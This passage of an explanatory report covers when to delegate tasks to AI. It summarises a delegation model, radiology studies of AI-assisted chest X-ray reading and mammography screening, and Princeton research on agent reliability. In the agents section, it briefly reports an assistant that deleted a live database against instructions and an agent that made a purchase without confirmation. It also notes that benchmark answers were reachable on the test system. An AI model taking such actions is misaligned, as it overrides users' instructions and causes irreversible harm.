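| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 61% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | over 99% | 0.90 |

At *R* = 0.5, the blind user should decline and get 0, so information is worth 0.18 per task, not 1.18. Its value peaks at 0.34 when *R* = 1. Information is worth less with a less accurate system because fewer tasks are worth delegating, and less with a more accurate one because there are fewer tasks to avoid. By *R* = 5, it is worth less than 0.001.

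Predictability is therefore worth most when the average error is close to what is tolerable given the stakes. It has some value when the average error is higher, and almost none when it is far lower. *R* depends on the job, so someone drafting party invitations may have a high *R*, while someone using the same system to calculate drug doses has a low one.

The last column allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of improvement. At *R* = 1, 2 and 5, halving the average error helps a blind user more than perfect information would. At *R* = 0.5, halving the error only brings the user to the point of indifference, while perfect information makes the system useful. The two improvements are equally valuable at an *R* of about 0.65, where the average error is about one and a half times the tolerable level. Halving is an arbitrary benchmark, and nobody can say in general whether it would be easier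 to achieve than perfect information.

In the model, a small change in average error can also turn under-delegation into over-delegation. Given what they know, a blind user reasonably keeps every task when *R* is just below 1, including about 61% that the system would do well enough, and reasonably delegates every task when *R* is just above 1, including the other 39% that it would not.

### Better systems with the same unevenness

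Gans treats scaling, meaning more data, computing power and engineering, as an increase in the density of points. This improves the system but leaves its relative jaggedness the same. Doubling the density on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the long ones still make up 80% of the distance. For randomly scattered points, too, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean no matter how many points there are.

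Gans suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores rise. That is true up to a point, but users are harmed by tasks on which the system is worse than the alternative, not by relative jaggedness. The share of such tasks falls from 39% at *R* = 1 to 12% at *R* = 2 and 0.3% at *R* = 5. In this model, scaling eventually makes unpredictable failure unimportant for any fixed job. It matters again only if people respond to better systems by giving them riskier work, which lowers *q*.

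Developers could also fill the largest gaps instead of adding knowledge everywhere. In general, the average error is (1 + CV²)/(6λ), where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. CV is 1 for random points and 0 for evenly spaced ones, so even spacing would halve the average error without adding any points.

Suppose a 10-metre stretch of the bridge has an 8-metre span and a 2-metre span. Averaged over every point on the stretch, the span underfoot is 6.8 metres long. Adding a pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span reduces this average to 3.6 metres, while adding one in the middle of the 2-metre span reduces it only to 6.6. A test that counted each span once would give both improvements the same score, an average of 3.3 metres. Developers who optimize for such a test have little reason to prefer splitting the longer span.

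A firm that relies on this kind of test may adopt a system too early. With random gaps, the test would overstate *R* by a factor of two. If the true value is 0.6, the firm would measure 1.2 and expect to gain 0.17 per task, but it would lose 0.67. A benchmark that samples real requests in proportion to how often people make them would avoid this flaw, because it would measure the error that users experience. Gans recommends reweighting benchmark scores in this way where usage data exist.

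Many AI systems can also spend extra time reasoning about a task, at extra cost. In Gans's model, reasoning supplies a second, imperfect estimate of the answer. If *q* is 1, reasoning costs 0.2 and the second estimate has an expected squared error of 0.5, an informed user should use reasoning whenever the original error exceeds about 0.43. Even on the worst tasks, combining the two estimates keeps the error below 0.5, so delegating still yields at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the informed user never needs to decline. A blind user has to use reasoning on every task or on none.

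### Learning where the system works

Nobody gives users a map of a system's errors, so they have to learn it from experience. Gans models a careful learner who assumes that similar tasks have similar error levels, always tests the task they are least sure about, and gets a noisy measurement of the error each time. After *t* tests, the greatest remaining uncertainty about any task, *m<sub>t</sub>*, satisfies

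*m<sub>t</sub>* ≤ 4*s*²*γ<sub>t</sub>* / (*t* − *t*₀)

Here *s*² is the noise in each measurement and *γ<sub>t</sub>* is the most that *t* tests can reveal about the map. The bound applies after *t*₀ tests, when the uncertainty has fallen to the level of the noise.

The bound falls more slowly when more independent features affect reliability and when reliability changes more abruptly between tasks. With a fairly rough map (a smoothness of one half in the standard formula), the bound shrinks approximately as *t*<sup>−1/(1+*d*)</sup> for *d* features. Halving it takes about four times as many tests with one feature and 64 times as many with five. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that workers earned less as the objects became more complicated. It also suggests that someone who uses AI for one standard form will learn its limits sooner than someone who asks it about everything.

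The formula sets an upper limit on how much uncertainty remains, so it guarantees a minimum speed of learning. Gans calls this a speed limit on mastery, which overstates the result, because the formula doesn't rule out faster learning. Users might happen to face a simple pattern, such as Marvin's small circles. On the other hand, the learner in the model can test dangerous tasks freely, which real users often cannot do.

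Caution can also stop people from learning. Suppose a user delegates a task only if the estimated error plus a safety margin is below *q*. If *q* = 1, the estimated error is 0.7 and the margin is 0.4, the total is 1.1, so the user keeps the task even though their best guess is that the system would do it well enough. If the user checks results only on delegated tasks, they learn nothing new about this one.

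A new version of the system may then be much better at tasks the user has stopped delegating, and the user will not find out. Gans calls this an abstention trap, a form of under-delegation that a lower average error does not fix. He shows that such improvements can be worth nothing to the user indefinitely if experience with one task reveals nothing about distant ones.

Users can escape the trap in several ways. An improvement on a task near the edge of what a user delegates can raise their confidence in neighbouring tasks, and then in tasks further out. People also hear about new abilities from colleagues or try a new version out of curiosity, though the formal result allows for neither. A firm could test each new version on a sample of the tasks it has been withholding, with little risk as long as nobody acts on the answers.

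The analysis of updates also assumes that a new version is never worse on any task, so an outdated map can make users too pessimistic but never leads them to trust the AI on a task it has become worse at. Real updates can introduce new errors, as the simulated ones did in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. A user with an outdated map may then delegate too many familiar tasks and too few unfamiliar ones.

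### Workers who save effort

Over-delegation need not come from ignorance. In an extension of the model, doing a task without AI takes a worker effort worth *c*, while the employer bears the loss from mistakes. The employer wants the worker to delegate only if 1 − 1/*R* is at least 0. The worker delegates if it is at least −*c*, that is, if

*R* ≥ 1/(1 + *c*)

If *c* is 0.25, the worker uses the system whenever *R* is at least 0.8. When *R* is exactly 0.8, the worker uses it knowing that this loses the employer 0.25 per task.

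Better information would reduce this problem but not remove it. A worker who could see the AI's error on each task would keep the tasks with the largest errors but still delegate those with an error between *q* and 1.25*q*. On those tasks, the effort saved outweighs the loss from error for the worker but not for the employer. The BCG consultants may have had a similar incentive, since one wrong recommendation hardly threatened their bonus.

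Gans also asks when an employer should require checks. In the model, a check reveals the expected error and lets the worker reject the task. For a firm that would otherwise delegate everything, the check is worth up to 0.34 per task at *R* = 1, but only about 0.05 at *R* = 2. Mandatory checking therefore makes most sense for systems that are almost good enough to use without it. Checking also has to take little effort compared with the task, which was not the case for the consultants.

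### How much depends on the assumptions

The model uses no data, and nobody can directly measure λ in a real system. Its exact numbers matter less than whether the general pattern holds under more realistic assumptions.

Random coverage is probably the least realistic of them. Developers collect more data on common tasks, and people ask about those tasks more often, so users may land in well-covered areas more often than the model implies. That would weaken or even reverse the inspection paradox. But coverage may also be more uneven than random scattering would make it. If gap lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few gaps are enormous, the average gap that users experience is almost six times the ordinary average with a tail parameter of 2.1, and infinite with a parameter of 2 or less.

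Randomly placed gaps also have no common cause, so users have to discover them one region at a time. Real failures often share a cause, such as misjudging size in everyday pictures, and this could make them easier to learn.

Squared error suits numerical estimates but not tasks with only right and wrong answers, though the model can be adapted to these. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 20, the expected payoff from delegating a task with error probability *p* is 1 − 21*p*. This is Gans's formula with *p* in place of *σ*² and 1/21 in place of *q*. A blind user still needs to know only the average error probability, and an informed user still benefits from sorting tasks.

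But the value of sorting depends heavily on how concentrated the errors are. An agent that gets 10% of tasks wrong has an *R* of about 0.48 at these stakes. With random gaps, an informed user would earn about 0.17 per task, compared with 0.80 in the earlier 100-task example, where all the errors fell into one recognizable group. The model may therefore understate the value of predictability for systems with a few clear weaknesses.

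The basic model also leaves out disproportionate harm from large errors. Two errors of size 1 do as much damage as one error of size 2, measured in *σ*². Gans relaxes this by subtracting a further *φ*(*σ*²/*q*)² from the payoff. With random gaps, the blind user's average payoff becomes

1 − 1/*R* − 1.8*φ*/*R*²

If *φ* is 1, the user should wait until *R* reaches about 1.93, nearly twice the accuracy that the basic model requires. It also becomes more valuable to know where the large errors are, because avoiding each one saves more. High-stakes users may then prefer a system with worse average performance but fewer extreme failures, while low-stakes users prefer the opposite.

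Even this version probably understates the danger of rare disasters. Very long gaps are extremely unlikely when points are scattered at random, so the model seldom produces an error dozens of times as large as the average. If one mistake can bankrupt a firm or kill a patient, a formula based on average payoffs may be the wrong guide altogether.

Like the 100-task example, the model assumes that a blind user knows the average error. If the true *R* is 0.5 but the user believes it is above 1, they delegate everything and lose 1 per task. Learning where the system fails would be worth 1.18 per task to them instead of 0.18. Learning only the true average would give them most of that gain, because they would stop using the system. Misinformed users, such as those who infer from one good answer that the system can handle a different question, may do worse than someone who knows only the average.

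Finally, the model assigns a value of 0 to the alternative to using AI, no matter how hard the task is. In reality, people may struggle with the same tasks as the system. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing people an AI system's confidence helped them judge when to trust it but hardly improved their decisions. The researchers suggest this was because people and the system mostly made mistakes on the same cases.

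## Radiology: systems that report how sure they are

Some AI systems report a confidence level with each answer, which could help users decide which tasks to delegate. In Gans's model, a user who sees the expected error on every task never does worse than one who knows only the average. Radiology is a good place to test whether this holds for real people, because many imaging systems give a probability or risk score for each image. Radiology also accounts for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that American regulators had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*.

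In one large study, radiologists who saw an AI system's probabilities for chest X-rays were no more accurate on average than those who did not. In another, on Swedish breast screening, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the programme found more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

### Chest X-rays with and without AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose former patients from chest X-rays. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and about 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system trained on 224,316 X-rays. It gives a probability that the patient has a particular condition, and the closer that probability is to 0 or 1, the more confident the system is.

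The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which includes doctors' notes and laboratory results. CheXpert uses only the X-ray. One group of radiologists read each patient once. A second group read the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and a third read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers measure how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changes when the AI's probability is available.

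For each condition, the radiologists estimated a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate CheXpert was and saw its output for 50 sample patients. Only 16% of the radiologists thought CheXpert was inaccurate.

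Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues defined the right answer as the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had both the X-ray and the clinical history. By this standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Its AUC, which measures how well it distinguishes patients with a condition from those without it, was 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI's estimate and a radiologist's would have an AUC of 0.88.

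But the AI's lead depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. When the researchers replaced the five experts with the average reading of the other participants, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. Participants may share some mistakes, which would make them look more accurate by this measure. But a panel of five can also be wrong, so the AI may not have been better than a typical radiologist.

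### Confident and uncertain predictions

The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions but did not become more accurate. With only the X-ray, their estimates differed from the experts' verdict (1 if the condition was present, 0 if not) by 0.226 on average. Adding the AI's probabilities changed this to 0.229, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the clinical history instead reduced it to 0.217. The radiologists also took about 4% longer to read the X-rays with AI.

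Lack of effort is a less likely explanation here than for the BCG consultants. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to earn $120 for accuracy, and the incentive made no detectable difference to their performance with or without AI.

The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, seeing its prediction made the radiologists more accurate. When the AI was unsure, seeing its prediction made them less accurate and led to more wrong decisions. There were too few predictions above 80% to show what happens when the AI is confident that a condition is present. Assistance also helped when the radiologists themselves were unsure, and did harm when they were already confident that the patient did not have the condition.

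The same radiologists made both kinds of delegation error. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who had seen its prediction, so they relied on it too little. When it was unsure, they let it influence them too much and would have done better without it. They made both mistakes even though they could see which predictions were uncertain.

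### Two errors in combining evidence

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines all the evidence by Bayes' rule. They express beliefs as odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and model the radiologist's final belief as

log(final odds) = *b* · log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* · log(own odds)

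The likelihood ratio is how much more often the AI makes this prediction for patients with the condition than for patients without it. An ideal reader gives both sources full weight, so *b* = *d* = 1. They also calculate the ratio only among patients who would have looked the same to them without AI, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

The radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading (an estimated 0.26 versus 0.88), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect, and it usually means double counting the same evidence.

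Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist thinks a particular patient has a 25% chance of having it, and a well-calibrated AI reports 40%. If the AI's prediction were independent evidence, its likelihood ratio would be

(0.40/0.60) / (0.15/0.85) ≈ 3.8

and an ideal reader would raise their estimate from 25% to 56%. With the weights that the researchers estimated, the radiologist raises it only to 35%.

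But the AI may have reacted to the same faint shadow that the radiologist already considered. If its prediction adds no other information, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 25%. If the AI usually reports 60% for shadows like this, a report of 40% is reassuring and the estimate should fall below 25%. The same increase to 35% can therefore be too small, too large or in the wrong direction, depending on how much the two readings overlap.

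Such a change can affect what happens to the patient. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the chance of disease is above one in three. In the example, a prediction that adds no information would therefore lead to an unnecessary follow-up.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why its uncertain predictions did harm. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts their estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so an ideal reader would also change any decision they change. This is strictly true only if radiologists give their own reading full weight, and the weight they give it, 0.88, is slightly lower. Double counting can do harm because it can move the estimate too far or in the wrong direction.

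The researchers divided the readings according to how treating the AI as independent evidence would move the estimate, compared with the ideal change:

| Change in the estimate | Share of readings | Effect of AI on distance from the experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

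A negative number means the radiologists became more accurate. Weighted by their share of readings, the three effects add up to about +0.002, so the gains and losses almost cancel.

The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. The ideal change is an estimate from a statistical model, and the researchers did not preregister how they would choose among explanations. They did, however, reject two alternatives in which radiologists took the overlap into account. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect, both in a new experiment and in the radiologists' data, which makes it less likely that people underweight only this system.

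### Sending cases to the radiologist or the AI

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case if a hospital knew only the AI's prediction. It could let the AI decide, give the case to a radiologist without AI, or give it to a radiologist who sees the prediction. The best option is the one that minimizes

*m* · *V* + *C*

where *V* is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, *m* is the cost of a missed diagnosis in dollars, and *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time, about $10 a case.

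A radiologist using AI is seldom the best option. When the AI reports high confidence that a condition is absent, it does better alone and takes no human time. When its prediction is uncertain, the radiologist does better without seeing it. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

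If radiologists combined the evidence ideally, they should usually work with the AI when a missed diagnosis is expensive. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI should still decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would reach the same decision. The advice to have either the radiologist or the AI decide a case, rather than both together, therefore depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes.

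The calculation also treats each condition separately, but a radiologist often checks an X-ray for many conditions, so letting the AI rule out one may save little time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases on which the AI was unsure. The averages also combine the 48% of radiologists who improved with AI with those who did not. Experience and accuracy without AI do not reliably predict who benefits, but *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found larger gains among radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy.

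Radiologists may also learn to use AI better over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all of them. Overall, the radiologists came to agree with the software more often, but they may not have learned to tell when it was right. Patient mortality did not change, but that is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy.

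Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, supports giving AI and radiologists separate roles. However, he says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that general medical systems that can handle routine work are "not there yet".

### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could show which mammograms need only one reading. It is the first completed randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

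Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to screening with AI or to standard double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If the software failed to process an examination, two radiologists read it as usual.

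The score determined the number of readers, but radiologists could also see it. For scores of 8 or more, they could display marks around suspicious areas after first reading the image without them. They also had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks and scores.

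Sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms they would read. Because the same people read for both groups, one group is unlikely to have had better radiologists.

The latest publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), adds two years of follow-up. It counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

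| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

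AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in detected cancers is 9% to 51%, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening would not increase the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. ecancer published a press release, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which claims that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial does not establish this. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

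Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and screening with AI did not find more of the least aggressive early tumours. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI helped find cancers that matter. That is plausible, but later screening rounds would provide better evidence.

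The higher sensitivity calls for the same caution. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. Finding a slow-growing tumour at screening therefore raises sensitivity, even if the woman would not have noticed anything for many years.

### A score for a person and a score for a rule

Both systems gave informative scores. In each case, the chest radiologists had to judge how much the probability added to their own reading to decide how much weight to give it. In Sweden, a rule based on the score determined whether a mammogram needed a second reader, so nobody had to make that judgment for this decision.

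Developers can also test such a rule in advance. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues ran a system with the same kind of 1-to-10 score on the earlier mammograms of 429 women from southern Sweden who later had interval cancers (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, 2021). It gave 143 of them the top score and marked the right place in 83, according to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. Two-thirds of the cancers did not get the top score, so it was clear before the trial that the AI would miss some cancers that people also miss.

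The researchers then checked for harm before the trial was complete. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, after 80,033 women had been screened, the detection rate was 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. This showed that cutting the number of readings had not reduced detection.

A single radiologist could hardly have learned as much from experience. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year in a programme like this would miss about eight cancers that appear before the next screening, and might not hear about them for up to two years. Even if they found out about every one, eight cases would be too few to tell whether a risk score of 7 is safe. The trial could measure such rare errors because it pooled results from more than 50,000 women in each group.

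An institution can therefore delegate part of a job to a system that makes mistakes, even if it can't predict each one. It needs to know how often mistakes occur at each score, how much harm they do, and whether the rest of the process catches them. The radiologist and the patient may be unable to predict individual failures, but the programme can know that the new rule as a whole works at least as well as the old one.

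This kind of routing probably needs an informative score. If the scores were random, the tenth of women whose mammograms got two readings would have only about a tenth of the cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, by contrast, an older version of one commercial system gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found. The chest X-ray experiment shows that an informative score is not enough, because people can combine it badly with what they already know.

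The two studies do not prove that rules are better than individual judgment, however, because they involve different diseases, AI systems and ways of measuring accuracy. MASAI also left the final decision to people who could see the score. A fair comparison would give two groups of radiologists the same scores, let one group choose which mammograms need a second reading, and make the other follow a fixed rule. The closest evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who estimated from past readings that routing cases by the AI's prediction works better than showing that prediction to every radiologist, but did not test this in a hospital.

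Delegation in the Swedish trial was also modest. The AI replaced most second readings, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial is therefore not evidence that a hospital could safely let AI interpret chest X-rays without a radiologist, even when the AI is confident.

### What makes breast screening unusually easy to test

Every breast screening case involves much the same decision about whether the woman needs further tests for cancer. The images were also very consistent, because all four sites took standard views with the same manufacturer's machines. An assistant that answers any question a user types has no comparable set of cases on which to measure its errors.

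Screening programmes can also check whether their decisions were right. Biopsies confirmed the cancers found at screening, and Sweden's cancer registries helped identify those that screening missed. But interval cancers are so rare that the researchers needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase. A company that uses AI to write strategy advice may never learn which recommendations were wrong, and it would have far fewer cases to check.

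The measured error rates also apply only to the version of the software that was tested. In the retrospective comparison of versions, an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share for interval cancers hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The new version was better at recognizing cancers that radiologists already found, but not those they had missed. A programme that installs a new version therefore needs to recheck its routing rule.

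The same applies to a new hospital, where different machines, patients or local reading habits could make the AI less accurate, or make its mistakes overlap more with those of the radiologists. MASAI can't show how large this loss would be, because all its sites were in one part of Sweden and most of its radiologists were experienced. Before relying on the score, a hospital could run the software on old mammograms with known outcomes to see how many cancers would get only one reading, but only a trial could show how radiologists behave once they see the scores.

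## AI agents: repeated runs, self-assessment and forecasts of failure

The Swedish trial could test a delegation rule because every mammogram called for much the same decision. People give AI agents many kinds of jobs, and an agent carries out each one in steps, such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a refund. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. In the earlier 100-task example, a task was worth delegating only if its chance of success exceeded 95.2%. To meet that threshold on a 100-step job, an agent would have to average fewer than about one error per 2,000 steps.

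Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes. If the agent fixes nine in ten, the same 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. But an agent that misreads the request at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still deliver the wrong thing.

An agent's actions can also take effect before anyone has looked at them, so checking the finished work can come too late. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

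### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single run. This gives the average error rate on those tasks but doesn't show whether the failures are random or systematic. Two other measures help. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* runs, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. If every run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

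pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>  and  pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. An agent that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20 has the same average error rate, but looks very different over five runs:

| | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks |
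|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 20% | 20% |
| At least one success in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
| Success in all five runs | 33% | 80% |
| Correct majority in five runs | 94% | 80% |

The right measure depends on the job. A programmer with good automatic tests can let the agent try five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 is the relevant number. For an airline, pass^5 is more informative, because the agent needs to treat the same refund request the same way every time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a request on three attempts and denies it on two.

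Without a test, the user could take the majority answer from several runs. For the first agent in the table, the majority of five runs would be right 94% of the time, just short of the 95.2% threshold, and the majority of seven would be right 97% of the time. This works for answers and drafts, but not for actions the agent has already taken, such as paying refunds.

Even the average error rate is hard to measure from one run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. If a firm chooses between two agents by comparing one run of each, a two-point difference may be due to chance.

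### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, argue that accuracy is only part of what makes an agent dependable. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge their systems and settled on four dimensions, with 12 metrics in all:

| Dimension | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources |
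| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after tool failures, changes in data formats or rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this could do |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The researchers report safety separately because a rare disaster would hardly affect an average.

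Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, since earlier research had found errors in the others. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail.

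According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were more reliable on τ-bench but barely improved on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although they were noticeably more accurate overall.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. An agent that fails 83% of its tasks still scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves little room for improvement. The most accurate agent's error rate is about three-quarters lower than the weakest agent's, and its reliability score is about half as far from perfect. Reliability still lags, but by less than it appears from the raw scores. The lack of progress on GAIA is stronger evidence of a lag because it doesn't depend on comparing two scales.

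Most models worked well despite tool failures, but their sensitivity to wording varied widely. Someone who has seen an agent handle a request therefore can't be sure it will do so again when the request is worded differently. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their behaviour varies more.

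The final version of the study corrects two problems in the first version. The original formula for consistency gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded in one of five runs or in four, so the Princeton team changed it. Agents could also find the answers to GAIA tasks in a file on the test system or on public websites, so the team removed the answers from the file and blocked common websites that host them.

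One objection is that better accuracy will eventually solve the problem, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep making benchmarks harder. Their reply is convincing for agents in general, but less so for a job that stays the same, where better accuracy can eventually make unpredictable failures unimportant, as in Gans's model.

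They also say that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts without review. This is more a judgment about stakes than an experimental finding, since such an agent can still be worth using without review if its errors do little harm.

The study covers two benchmarks and uses one set of supporting software for each, so the same models might behave differently on other tasks or with other software. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, which may be more reliable.

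### Better calibration without better warnings

After each run, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models' estimates were much closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, meaning how well the estimates separated successful runs from failed ones, improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, and some of the most recent models were worse at it.

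The most accurate of the 15 agents had an AUC of 0.54, so its confidence separated successes from failures barely better than guessing. An agent that solved only 47% of the tasks reached 0.68. The highest AUC was 0.75, from an agent with 75% accuracy and the best calibration.

Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained the newer models to be less overconfident, but they can't confirm this because the companies don't publish their training methods. Higher success rates could also explain part of the improvement. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task. If its success rate rises from 17% to 80%, the gap between confidence and success shrinks from 73 points to 10. Its discrimination doesn't improve, because it still reports the same confidence on the tasks it fails as on those it completes.

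That knowledge may be easier to get on τ-bench, where the agent has a limited set of actions and the simulated customer's replies may show whether a problem remains. On GAIA, the agent may read an outdated web page or miss a better source without any sign that something is wrong.

Even on τ-bench, low confidence was a poor warning of failure. For most models, discarding the results with the lowest confidence improved accuracy no more than discarding results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Because there were only 26 tasks and few failures, small differences between models may be due to chance.

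The agent gives these scores after the run, so a user could use them only to decide which finished work to check. This could save time when the work is a draft, but the user needs a warning before the agent issues a refund or deletes a file.

### Failing the same way every time

Princeton's consistency scores give a rough idea of how many failures are random. For a task on which a share *p̂* of the runs succeeds, outcome consistency is

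(2*p̂* − 1)²

The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and close to 0 if the results are evenly split. With only five runs, chance agreement raises the score a little, so a task that succeeds half the time would score 0.20 on average.

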